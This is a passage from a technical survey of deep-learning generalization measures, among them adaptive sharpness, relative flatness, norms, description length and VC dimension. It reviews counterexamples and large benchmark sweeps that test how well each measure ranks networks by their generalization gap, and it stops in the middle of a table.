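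Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show that the invariance of adaptive sharpness also covers the rescalings found in residual networks and, in places only approximately, in vision transformers. They also found that it often predicted generalization poorly. Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the classifier, because doubling the output weights changes the adaptive sharpness of the cross-entropy loss but leaves every predicted label unchanged. Dividing the outputs for each input by their standard deviation removes this dependence. Biases, the constants added to a unit's input, need a separate, fixed perturbation scale because shifting them can also leave the function unchanged.

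Adaptive sharpness is invariant to rescaling, but unlike the ordinary trace, it can change when one rotates the hidden units. Suppose two hidden units are linear, so that f(x) = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)x. Setting both a and w to (1, 0) gives the same function as setting both to (0.71, 0.71). With the same training example as before, the ordinary trace is 2 in both cases, but adaptive sharpness falls from 2 to 1.

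*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) measures flatness one layer at a time. For a layer with a single output, the measure is the squared norm of the layer's weights times the trace of its Hessian. With several outputs, it sums the corresponding products over all pairs of outputs. In the one-unit network, the measure is a²w² for either layer, which equals 1 in both settings.

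Relative flatness stays the same when whole layers are rescaled, but it can change when single units in the layer below are rescaled. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, the output weights are (1, 1) and the hidden units' values are (1, 1). The measure is then the sum of the squared weights times the sum of the squared values, or 2 × 2 = 4. Rescaling one unit changes the weights to (10, 1) and the values to (0.1, 1), and the measure rises to 101 × 1.01, or about 102. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by first rescaling each unit according to its spread over the training examples.

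For a linear model with squared loss, relative flatness is a constant times the squared norm of the weights, while the ordinary Hessian doesn't depend on the weights. The repair therefore turns sharpness into a norm in this simplest case. The link between relative flatness and generalization also depends on the assumption that labels stay constant in a small neighbourhood of each training example's features. In an experiment with artificial data, the correlation with the generalization gap disappeared when this assumption was false. The general bound is also weak, since its leading factor is n^(−2/(4+m)) for n examples and m features, which is still 0.73 with 50,000 examples and 64 features.

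In *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) extend relative flatness to convolutional networks. They cite an experiment in which steering networks away from flat solutions delayed their generalization. They also derive an exact trace for a final convolutional layer whose outputs are averaged over the image. For one image, the trace is the squared length of the averaged features times the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the predicted probability of each class. With two classes, raising the network's confidence from 90% to 99% makes this trace about nine times smaller without changing the predicted label.

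*Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) divides the eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian by their sum and measures how uneven they are, using the negative of an entropy. With activations such as ReLU that scale with their input, rescaling a whole layer doesn't change the measure, because it multiplies all of that layer's eigenvalues by the same factor. Rescaling a single unit can change it. If a layer has two equal eigenvalues and rescaling one unit multiplies one of them by 100, the order-2 version rises from −0.69 to −0.02. Multiplying the whole loss by 100 has no effect, because the measure ignores the overall amount of curvature.

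None of these repairs covers every smooth change of coordinates. If each weight is stored as its difference from its starting value, the Hessian stays the same, but adaptive sharpness and relative flatness change because the stored numbers have different sizes. The learning coefficient λ is invariant under such changes, but invariance alone does not make a measure informative. In the one-unit network, λ is 1/2 whatever positive answer the example has.

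### Flattest models that fail on new data

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked whether the flattest interpolating models always generalize. Their inputs were lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label was the product of the first two. They used squared loss and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. In experiments, they trained with SAM on one example at a time, a method known to favour a small trace.

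| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest models generalize? | Did SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

Without biases, the flattest models have an expected squared error of roughly d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Learning the same rule with the tangent kernel takes on the order of d² examples. The proof shows that a small trace forces a small norm, computed by multiplying the length of each hidden unit's input weights by the size of its output weight and adding up the products. (For batch normalization, the theorem covers models close to the flattest and requires a specially structured training set, though SAM generalized without one.)

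With biases, a flattest model can memorize its training set. Each hidden unit turns on for only one training example, and its output weight supplies the label. On any other input, all the units are off and the output is 0, which counts as an error. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, this model is right on about one input in ten million. A ReLU unit without a bias cannot isolate an example, because it is on for one of every pair of opposite inputs x and −x unless its weighted input is zero.

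The trace fails to detect memorization because, at a perfect fit, it depends only on the output's gradients at the training examples. Suppose a hidden unit has value h on an example and output weight v, both positive. It adds vh to the output and h² + r²v² to the squared length of the gradient, where r is the length of the input after appending a 1 for the bias. Since h² + r²v² is at least 2rvh, an output of size 1 requires a squared gradient length of at least 2r, however many units contribute. For d = 30, r is √31 and the smallest possible trace is 4√31, or about 22.3. The memorizing model reaches this value, and so does a correct model with four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two inputs.

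The parameter norm separates these two models. At the smallest trace, the correct model has a sum of squared weights, including biases, of about 68. A model that gives each of the 100 examples its own unit, switched off for every other possible input, requires a sum of about 113,000. Training for flatness and training for a small norm also gave different results. SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but it generalized much worse, and its performance on new data began to decline after 4,000 passes through the training set.

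Networks with layer normalization also have flattest models that memorize, but SAM generalized almost perfectly on these networks, so a small trace alone can't explain its success. These experiments use artificial data and shallow networks, but the memorizing construction works at any depth for networks with biases, as long as no training input lies within the convex hull of the others.

### Norms that grow while the error falls

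The norm also has counterexamples. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on MNIST subsets of different sizes. They stopped each run when the network classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10, so that differences in margin would not explain differences in norm.

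As the number of examples n grew, the test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. With ten times as much data, the error fell by a factor of about 2.7, the distance rose by a factor of at least 2.5, and the product rose by a factor of about ten.

Norm-based generalization bounds divide by √n, where n is the size of the training set, so they can still shrink if the norm grows slowly enough, for example as n^0.4. But the product of spectral norms grows too fast, and the two bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter computed increased at least as fast as n^0.68. Bounds based on counting weights do shrink as the training set grows, although they fail the random-label test, which norm-based measures pass.

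The runs used a batch size of 1, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Measuring distance from a better central point than the starting weights would not have solved the problem, because networks trained from the same starting point on two separate samples also moved further apart as n grew. Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed cases, including a linear classifier, in which any bound that covers a whole set of models is nearly vacuous, even if the set contains only models that gradient descent returns and that have a small test error. Their result does not rule out useful bounds for training with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

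Whether a norm grows can depend on which norm training minimizes. The ℓr norm of a list of weights is the r-th root of the sum of |w|^r over all weights w. Many tiny weights contribute more to the norm when r is small. For one weight of 1 and 10,000 weights of 0.01, the ℓ1 norm is 101 but the ℓ2 norm is about 1.4.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓr norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, studied linear models with more weights than examples and independent Gaussian inputs. Training selects the interpolating model with the smallest ℓp norm, for some p above 1 and at most 2, and one then measures the ℓr norm of that model for some r between 1 and p. With enough data, the measured norm levels off if r is above 2(p − 1). If r is below that threshold, the norm keeps growing as

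n^(1/r − 1/(2(p − 1))).

When r = 1.2, the measured norm can behave differently for the same true rule, depending on which norm training minimizes. If training minimizes the ℓ1.5 norm, the threshold is 1 and the measured norm levels off. If training minimizes the ℓ1.9 norm, the threshold is 1.8 and the measured norm grows as n^0.28, nearly doubling with ten times the data.

The difference comes from two competing effects. As n grows, evidence accumulates for the few weights that matter, but fitting every label exactly also spreads small values over the many that do not. In experiments with 50,000 weights, only one of which had a true effect, the predicted change of regime occurred at about 1,400 examples for p = 1.5. For p = 1.9 it did not occur within the range tested, and the norms grew roughly as √n throughout.

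Diagonal linear networks, in which each input's coefficient is a product of weights, showed the same patterns when the size of the starting weights changed. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis suggest that a similar effect may explain why path norms reverse their trend in trained image networks.

### How the code changes description length

Suppose a code stores each weight of the one-unit network to two decimal places. With a = w = 1, the rounding error in the output is at most about 1%. With a = 10 and w = 0.1, it can be about 5%, so the same accuracy requires more digits. A code that stores two significant digits instead gives both settings the same relative precision.

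Kolmogorov complexity reduces the dependence on the code but does not remove it. Any two universal programming languages can each run an interpreter for the other. By the invariance theorem, switching between them changes the length of the shortest program for any string by at most the length of the longer interpreter, which is the same for all strings.

The constant in the invariance theorem becomes negligible for long enough strings, but the theorem puts no limit on its size. Suppose model P takes 2,000 bits in language A and model Q takes 6,000. Define language B so that the program "0" prints Q, while "1" followed by any program from A does what that program does. Q now takes one bit and P takes 2,001. The theorem still holds, with a constant of about 6,000, but Q is now simpler than P.

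The choice of language affects any guarantee based on code length. With 50,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, the bound on the generalization gap under language A is 12 percentage points for P and 20 for Q. Under language B, the bound is still 12 points for P but only 0.6 for Q. Both sets of bounds are valid if one fixes the language before seeing the data.

More data can outweigh the choice of language. If Q encodes the labels with 0.01 fewer bits per example than P, a two-part code in language A is shorter with P up to 400,000 examples and shorter with Q after that. In language B, it is shorter with Q from the start, so at 50,000 examples the model that gives the shorter message depends on the language. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude from such dependence that the simplicity of an individual model is not a stable property.

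### One parameter and infinite capacity

The number of parameters also depends on how one describes a family of functions. A classifier that predicts "yes" where sin(αx) is positive and "no" where it is negative has one parameter, α. The family of these classifiers has infinite VC dimension because α can be chosen to produce any finite list of labels at the inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on.

To find α, start with 1, add 10^i for each i where the i-th input should be labeled "no", and multiply the total by π. For the labels no, yes, no, this gives α = (1 + 10 + 1,000)π = 1,011π. At the three inputs, the angle αx is 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. Removing full turns of 2π leaves 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π, so the sine is negative, positive and negative, as required. At any input, that input's own power of ten adds half a turn if it is in the sum, larger powers add only full turns, and smaller ones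 add too little to change the sign.

This construction also separates other notions of simplicity. Any α strictly between 1,010π and 1,020π gives the same three labels. The interval is still 10π wide with more labels, so by this measure a solution that memorizes a hundred labels is as flat as one that memorizes three. But the size of α can grow tenfold with each extra label. Its description length grows too, because almost every sequence of n yes-or-no labels requires about n bits. The family has unlimited capacity because one real number can encode unlimited information.

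### Changes of weights, code and target

The table shows whether each measure can change when we rescale layers without changing the function, switch to another code, or replace the labels and retrain on the same inputs. A dash means the measure doesn't use a code. Ideally, a measure stays the same when the function is unchanged, but a measure that never changes with the labels cannot pass the random-label test.

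| Measure | Rescaled layers | Another code | Another target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights, VC dimension | Same | – | Same |
| ℓ2 norm of the weights | Changes | – | Changes |
| Path norm | Same | – | Changes |
| Eigenvalues and ridge count of a fixed kernel | Same | – | Same |
| Eigenvalues of the trained tangent kernel | Change | – | Change |
| Trace, largest eigenvalue and ridge count of the Hessian | Change | – | Change, except in linear models with squared loss |
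| Adaptive sharpness, relative flatness, Rényi sharpness | Same, for layer-wise measures where required | – | Can change |
| Local learning coefficient | Same | – | Can change |
| Description length of the weights | Depends on the code | Changes | Changes |
| Kolmogorov complexity of the function | Same | Changes by at most a constant | Changes |

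## Large sweeps that score one measure at a time

A counterexample proves that a measure can fail, but it may involve weights that training rarely reaches. To test measures on ordinary networks, researchers train hundreds or thousands of networks with different settings and compute each measure on all of them. They then check whether each measure ranks the networks in the same order as their generalization gaps.

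### Three scores for a ranking

Suppose someone trains four networks, using two depths and two learning rates. (The learning rate sets the size of the training steps.)

| Network | Layers | Learning rate | Measure | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.01 | 5 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 6 | 18 |
| C | 4 | 0.01 | 1 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 10 |

Four networks make six pairs. In the four pairs that combine a shallow network with a deep one, the shallow network has both the higher measure and the larger gap, so the two rankings agree. The rankings disagree on the other two pairs, A with B and C with D. Kendall's coefficient, τ, is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

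Depth alone produces this positive score. Among networks of the same depth, the one with the lower measure has the larger gap, so anyone who used the measure to choose a learning rate would choose wrongly. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a score, Ψ, that compares only networks differing in a single setting. In the example, τ is 1 when only the depth changes and −1 when only the learning rate changes, so Ψ, their average, is 0. For the networks in their sweep, they calculated that a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.36 but a Ψ of 0.11.

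Ψ can be high simply because a setting changes the measure and the gap separately, with no link between the two. Conditional mutual information is meant to help with this. It is how much knowing the order of two networks by the measure reduces uncertainty about their order by the gap, once some of the settings are known. Jiang and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and take the lowest value over every choice of up to two known settings.

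In the example, the value is 0.08 if one knows neither setting. If one knows the depth, it is 1, because the measure then always reverses the right order, which is as informative as always giving the right order. The final score is the lower value, 0.08. A high score means that the measure stays informative whichever of these settings one knows, but it doesn't show whether the measure rises or falls with the gap.

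### Ten thousand convolutional networks

Jiang and colleagues scored more than 40 measures. They varied seven settings, with three values each: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimizer and dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training). They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations. They repeated the sweep five times and also ran it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, for a total of more than 10,000 networks.

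They stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the networks that trained fastest would have fitted the data more closely, and the training loss alone would have predicted the gap. They left out data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, for a similar reason. The final training loss still differed somewhat between networks, and it had a τ of 0.15.

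The table gives the scores for the main measures. The sharpness bound divides the norm of the weights by the size of the largest perturbation that keeps the training error below 10% even in the worst direction. The PAC-Bayes bound does the same for random perturbations. The relative versions scale each weight's perturbation to the size of that weight and leave out the norm.

| Measure | τ, CIFAR-10 | Ψ, CIFAR-10 | τ, SVHN | Ψ, SVHN |
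|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.62 | −0.33 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| ℓ2 norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Relative PAC-Bayes perturbation | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
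| Relative sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

Relative sharpness did best. Its Ψ was slightly higher than that of an observer who sees the true gaps with random noise of 2 percentage points added, though the observer's τ was much higher. The noise lowers Ψ more than τ because networks that differ in one setting often have similar gaps.

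Several measures ranked the networks backwards. The number of weights did so because deeper networks had smaller generalization gaps. The spectral-norm bound correlated negatively with the gap for all seven settings, including −0.91 for depth and −0.76 for dropout. More dropout usually narrowed the gap but raised the bound. The number of steps needed to reach a loss of 0.1 also correlated negatively with the gap (Ψ = −0.28), so networks that fit the data more slowly tended to generalize better.

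How well sharpness predicted generalization depended on the formula. One sharpness bound had the lowest Ψ of any measure on CIFAR-10, −0.54. It scales perturbations to the size of the weights but measures the weights' distance from their starting values. Since the sharpness family contained both the best and the worst measure, the claim that "sharpness predicts generalization" means little unless it specifies the formula.

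A norm's dependence on depth can also affect whether it appears to work. The product of the layers' spectral norms had a τ of −0.56. A variant that the paper calls a sum had identical scores on the six settings other than depth, but its score for depth was 0.91 instead of −0.91. That difference raised its τ to 0.10, although it was no better than the product at comparing networks of the same depth.

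Conditional mutual information shows how much of each measure's score came from depth. With no settings known, it is 0.22 for the spectral bound, 0.17 for relative sharpness and 0.10 for the path norm. Knowing the depth lowers it to 0.08 for the spectral bound and 0.03 for the path norm, but only to 0.14 for relative sharpness. The minimum over known settings is 0.024 for the path norm, 0.054 for relative sharpness and 0.056 for a version of the spectral bound measured from the starting weights. The last two are the most informative measures by this minimum, and they ranked the networks in opposite directions.

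The paper reports some figures inconsistently. It gives a Ψ of 0.31 for the path norm in its comparison of norms but 0.28 in its full list, and it reports the inverse of the margin once with positive scores and once with the signs reversed. The overall pattern for sharpness and spectral norms doesn't depend on these entries.

### Worst-case errors

A measure can have a low average error and still fail completely in some cases. If it ranks networks correctly in nine comparisons and wrongly in the tenth, its average error is only 10%, but it is useless to someone choosing between the networks in the tenth. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory should predict reasonably well under all the conditions it is supposed to cover, and scores measures by their worst comparison.

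That range has to have limits. One valid bound on a linear classifier's error depends on the norm of the trained weights, but rescaling those weights after training changes the norm without changing the error. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore require a measure to work only under a family of changes that the experimenter chooses in advance.

In their experiments, a comparison consists of two configurations that differ in one setting, such as a depth of 3 and a depth of 4. They trained each configuration ten times with different random seeds, which gives 100 pairs of networks. The sign error is the share of pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose generalization gaps clearly differ. Random ordering would give a sign error of 0.5. The robust sign error is the highest sign error over all comparisons. The average sign error corresponds to (1 − Ψ)/2, so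 the relative sharpness measure's Ψ of 0.52 in the 2019 sweep corresponds to an average sign error of 0.24.

They tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using about 1.6 million pairs of networks, and varied the learning rate, width, depth, training-set size and dataset. Every measure had a robust sign error of 1, meaning that in at least one comparison it ranked the networks wrongly for every seed.

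All the measures do equally badly in the worst case, so this result can't be used to rank them. The test is also severe, because a measure can fail it on a single odd comparison among thousands. The results for each setting are more useful.

- Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would narrow the gap. Some bounds based on the sum of squared weights in each layer did not, because they grew with the training set in shallow, narrow networks.
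- Many measures failed in most comparisons of depth. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when the depth went from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5, and nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
- All measures had a robust error close to 1 for width. Extra width hardly changed the gap, and only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons remained after the researchers removed those with differences too small to measure reliably.
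- Norms did better than other measures when the learning rate changed.

On average, part of the 2019 ranking held in the later sweep. The path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures based on flatness again did fairly well, and products of spectral norms did badly. For depth on CIFAR-10, however, the path norm scored 0.93 in 2019, equivalent to an error of about 3%, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure much better than chance. Most of the 2019 networks used dropout and none of the later ones did, and the 2019 analysis did not remove differences that were too small to measure. A measure's score therefore describes its performance on a particular population of networks.

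### The 2020 prediction contest

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to find better complexity measures. Entrants submitted code that computes a measure from a trained network and its training data. The contest used eight collections of convolutional networks, each trained on one image dataset with varied settings. Entrants could download two for practice. The organizers ran the code on the other six and scored each measure by conditional mutual information. They published the scores on two of these six during the contest, but the last four stayed hidden and decided the result.

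Nearly all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, so training accuracy did little to distinguish them. The files did not show which optimizer had trained a network or whether the training had used dropout. The organizers chose these architectures partly because two networks with the same architecture and regularization, both with perfect training accuracy, could differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

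The entries went well beyond the usual norms and sharpness measures. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020) used the network's internal representations of the data. *Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (2020) compared the complexity of the boundary between classes with that of the data, but its scores varied a lot and were not competitive with the best.

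For the eighth-placed entry, Mežnar and Škrlj (2020), in *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning*, defined seven simple scores, including the margin, the training loss and the share of weights that had moved far from their starting values. Each could count positively, count negatively or be left out, which gives 2,187 combinations, and they chose the one that did best on the practice networks. That combination included the share of weights that had moved far and two scores for how much accuracy fluctuates when one trains the network for five passes at different learning rates, but not the margin or the training loss. Such a combination may predict well, but it doesn't correspond to any single notion of simplicity.

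Researchers continued to use the contest's networks after it ended. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, studied the distance from a training example to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Large distances often did not correspond to low error. Mouton got better results by measuring distance only along directions in which the data vary, and this version outperformed other recent measures on the contest's benchmark. The improvement came from using the structure of the inputs, which a norm of the weights does not measure.

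### Trends that reverse in pooled data

In the four-network example, the measure rises with the gap overall but falls with it at each depth. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a real case in the two practice collections, which contained 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 trained on SVHN. They grouped the networks by depth and compared several measures with test accuracy. A complexity measure should correlate negatively with accuracy.

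One measure was the logarithm of each layer's squared spectral norm, averaged over the layers. Another used the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of a layer's squared weights. The third was their own measure, the exponent of a power law fitted to the largest eigenvalues computed from each weight matrix. The exponent describes the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, and multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change it. The table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and test accuracy for the SVHN groups.

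| Layers | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Power-law exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| 10, all batch sizes | 0.60 | −0.53 | −0.67 |
| 10, large batches only | 0.47 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| 13 | 0.01 | −0.84 | −0.74 |

Within three of the four groups, networks with a larger spectral norm were clearly more accurate, the opposite of what norm-based bounds suggest. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, a smaller spectral norm went with higher accuracy. The power-law exponent correlated with accuracy in the expected direction within every group but in the wrong direction in the pooled data. Someone who looked only at the pooled networks would have preferred the spectral norm, even though it is a poor guide for choosing a batch size or weight decay at a fixed depth.

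The table also shows τ values of opposite signs for two norms of the same weight matrices. In the 10-layer group trained only with large batches, τ is 0.47 for the spectral norm and −0.87 for the Frobenius norm. The spectral norm depends only on a layer's largest singular value, while the Frobenius norm depends on all of them, so training can raise one and lower the other.

Neither trend reversed for the CIFAR-10 networks, where a larger spectral norm went with higher accuracy both within groups and overall. Martin and Mahoney suggest combining their exponent with the spectral norm, which removed the reversal on SVHN. The evidence for this remedy is less clear than the evidence for the reversal, because on CIFAR-10 the combination had almost no correlation with accuracy in five of the six groups and a strong correlation with the wrong sign (0.70) in the other.

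### Fractal dimensions and the ordinary norm

The fractal dimension is another way to count dimensions, and researchers have used it to bound the generalization gap. It measures how fast the number of small balls needed to cover a shape grows as the balls shrink. If halving the radius doubles the number of balls, the dimension is 1, as for a smooth curve, and if it quadruples the number, the dimension is 2. The shape here is the path the weights take during training, and a more jagged path has a higher dimension.

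Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, tested this idea on networks trained with six learning rates and six batch sizes. After each network converged, they trained it for another 5,000 steps and estimated the dimension of that part of the path in two ways, using distances between the weights and using differences between the losses on the training examples. For comparison, they included the ℓ2 norm of the final weights and the learning rate divided by the batch size. The table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and the generalization gap.

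| Network and task | Dimension, from weights | Dimension, from losses | ℓ2 norm | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.81 | −0.84 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.61 | 0.71 | −0.88 | −0.90 |
| Alexnet, CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | −0.14 | −0.91 | −0.91 |

The plain norm had the strongest correlation of the three measures in every row, but a larger norm went with a larger gap for house prices and a smaller gap for image classification. The norm is therefore a better predictor than the fractal dimensions when fitted separately to each task, but it fails as a complexity measure on all three classification experiments, because a complexity measure should rise with the gap. Its advantage also depends on the score. On Ψ, both fractal dimensions did slightly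 better than the norm for the 7-layer MNIST networks, at 0.88 and 0.90 against −0.83.

The last column suggests why the norm did so well on images. The ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is known before training, predicted the gap at least as well, so the norm may have been predictive mainly because it reflected the training settings. That would also explain why it scored only slightly above zero in the 2019 sweep on CIFAR-10, where Jiang and colleagues stopped all runs at the same loss and used weight decay in most of them. Tan and colleagues used no weight decay and kept training after the networks had converged, so in classification the norm could keep growing.

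The fractal dimensions have a similar problem. Tan and colleagues tested whether, at a fixed batch size, the dimension still carried information about the gap once the learning rate was known. For the MNIST networks, 20 of the 24 tests found no significant link, though with so few settings that doesn't prove there is none. For house prices, only 4 of the 24 tests found no significant link.

They also trained networks that started from weights fitted to random labels, which makes the final network generalize worse. Both fractal dimensions should therefore be higher for these networks than for normally trained ones. They were higher with AlexNet, but lower with a 5-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. When the researchers varied the width of a convolutional network, neither dimension tracked the generalization gap.

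### A 2026 benchmark with altered test images

All these sweeps used test images of the same kind as the training images. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the measures still rank networks correctly when the test images are degraded. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10: a three-layer convolutional network, a 32-layer residual network and a Network-in-Network model like those in the 2019 sweep. They tested the networks on the ordinary test images, on copies with common corruptions and on sequences of small perturbations. The gap is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on the altered images.

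Besides the older families of measures, they included information criteria, which add a complexity penalty to the training loss, and calibration measures, which compare a network's predicted probabilities with how often it is right. They computed every measure from the original CIFAR-10 data, without the altered images.

Sharpness measures were the most consistent, and many had a positive Ψ for both the ordinary gap and the gap on altered images. Norms and margins gave mixed results. Several optimization measures, information criteria and calibration measures were weak on ordinary images but useful on altered ones. The calibration result came mostly from one architecture, Network-in-Network, which had an average Ψ of 0.36 on corrupted images, compared with 0.04 for the small convolutional network and 0.09 for the residual network.

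Nakai and colleagues also computed sign errors for each setting. For Network-in-Network on corrupted images, many measures did about as well as chance or worse when the learning rate changed, but a broad range did better when the weight decay changed. Someone tuning the learning rate therefore can't rely on a high average score to choose a measure.

Their most practical test used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 sets of candidates. Each choice is scored by its regret, which is 0 if the chosen network has the smallest gap on altered images in its set and 1 if it has the largest. For example, if the gaps in a set run from 20 to 40 points and the chosen network has a gap of 24, the regret is 0.2.

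| Selection rule | Mean regret | 95% interval | Choice among the best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness scaled to weights, from starting point | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 | 58% |
| Size of the gradient with respect to the input | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 | 65% |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 | 62% |
| Accuracy on held-out ordinary images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 | 58% |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 | 50% |
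| Calibration error | 0.206 | 0.138–0.283 | 42% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 | 20% |

Sharpness and input gradients had the lowest regret, but their intervals overlap with that of held-out accuracy, so it is unclear whether they improve on keeping some ordinary images for validation. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat sets that share networks as independent. A small gap also doesn't guarantee high accuracy. The table covers only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a limit the researchers did not fix in advance.

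The rule in the top row has almost the same name as the measure with the lowest Ψ in the 2019 sweep. If the two formulas match, the same quantity was the worst at ranking networks on ordinary images and among the best at selecting networks for altered images. Individual sharpness measures apparently changed rank between the two studies, although the family as a whole kept its rank.

### Sizes and tasks tested

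These controlled sweeps mostly used image classifiers that are small by current standards. The 2019 networks had at most 25 convolutional layers, and the contest included collections of networks with 1 million or 2.5 million weights. The images were at most 32 pixels wide, including the contest's photographs of flowers and pets, which the organizers had shrunk. Only the house-price networks of Tan and colleagues were trained to predict a number.

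Martin and Mahoney cite their earlier work on hundreds of published vision and language models, in which a combination of the power-law exponent and the spectral norm predicted trends in quality from the weights alone. They also cite a more detailed 2022 study of language-processing models that compared similar measures of shape and scale. Published models often differ in data, architecture and training at once, so comparing them can't isolate one setting as Ψ does. The image networks in the sweeps were also trained until they fitted nearly every example, which is unusual when pretraining large language models. A high score for sharpness on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that sharpness would rank language models correctly.

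## Studies that take two measures on the same networks

A sweep that scores one measure at a time cannot show whether a norm adds information that sharpness lacks. In 2017 Neyshabur and colleagues argued that sharpness must be combined with a norm to explain generalization. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with true and random labels, and measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss when each weight w could move by up to 0.0005 × (|w| + 1). In some comparisons, the network trained on random labels was less sharp than the one trained on true labels.

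Their proposal came from a PAC-Bayes bound. Suppose one adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight, and let the sharpness be the average rise in training loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss of the noisy network on new data is at most

training loss + sharpness + 4√((‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2n/δ))/n),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and n is the number of training examples. More noise makes the sharpness larger and the norm term smaller. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05, a squared norm of 100 and a Hessian trace of 2, the sharpness and the norm term add up to about 1.28 at σ = 0.1, 0.48 at σ = 0.4 and 1.14 at σ = 1.

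Neyshabur and colleagues considered the exact formula too loose to rely on, so they plotted sharpness against the norm term as the noise varied. At a sharpness of 0.05, networks trained on random labels had larger norms than networks trained on true labels. When they added randomly labelled images to 10,000 correctly labelled ones to make the networks generalize worse, the two measures together did better than sharpness alone. On MNIST, the two measures together tracked the falling test error as a two-layer network grew to 128 hidden units, but not beyond that width.

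In the 2019 sweep, measures that combined sharpness and norm into one number had a Ψ of only 0.36 to 0.40, and removing the norm changed little. To test whether the formula for combining them was the problem, Cheng and colleagues kept the two numbers separate.

### Sixteen pairs and a test of their order

Cheng and colleagues combined four sharpness measures with four norms. Two of the sharpness measures are the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, scaled by the size of the weights as in adaptive sharpness. The other two are finite-scale versions of these, which use the rise in loss when the weights move a substantial distance. The finite-scale trace is the average rise in loss under random noise, divided by σ², where the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of σ times that weight's size. In the main results σ is 0.5, so a typical weight moves by about half its value.

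The norms are the ℓ2 norm of the weights (the parameter norm), the path norm, the product of spectral norms and a function norm. The function norm depends only on the network's outputs for a fixed set of reference inputs. It is the square root of the sum of the squared class scores, after the average score for each input has been subtracted from that input's scores. For a single input with scores 3, 1 and −1, the centred scores are 2, 0 and −2, and the function norm is √8, or about 2.8. All weight settings that compute the same function have the same function norm, but doubling every score doubles the function norm without changing any predicted label.

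To test a pair of measures without choosing a formula, Cheng and colleagues looked only at cases where one network is lower on both measures. That network should have the smaller gap. The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of these cases in which it has the larger gap instead. Take four networks:

| Network | Sharpness | Norm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
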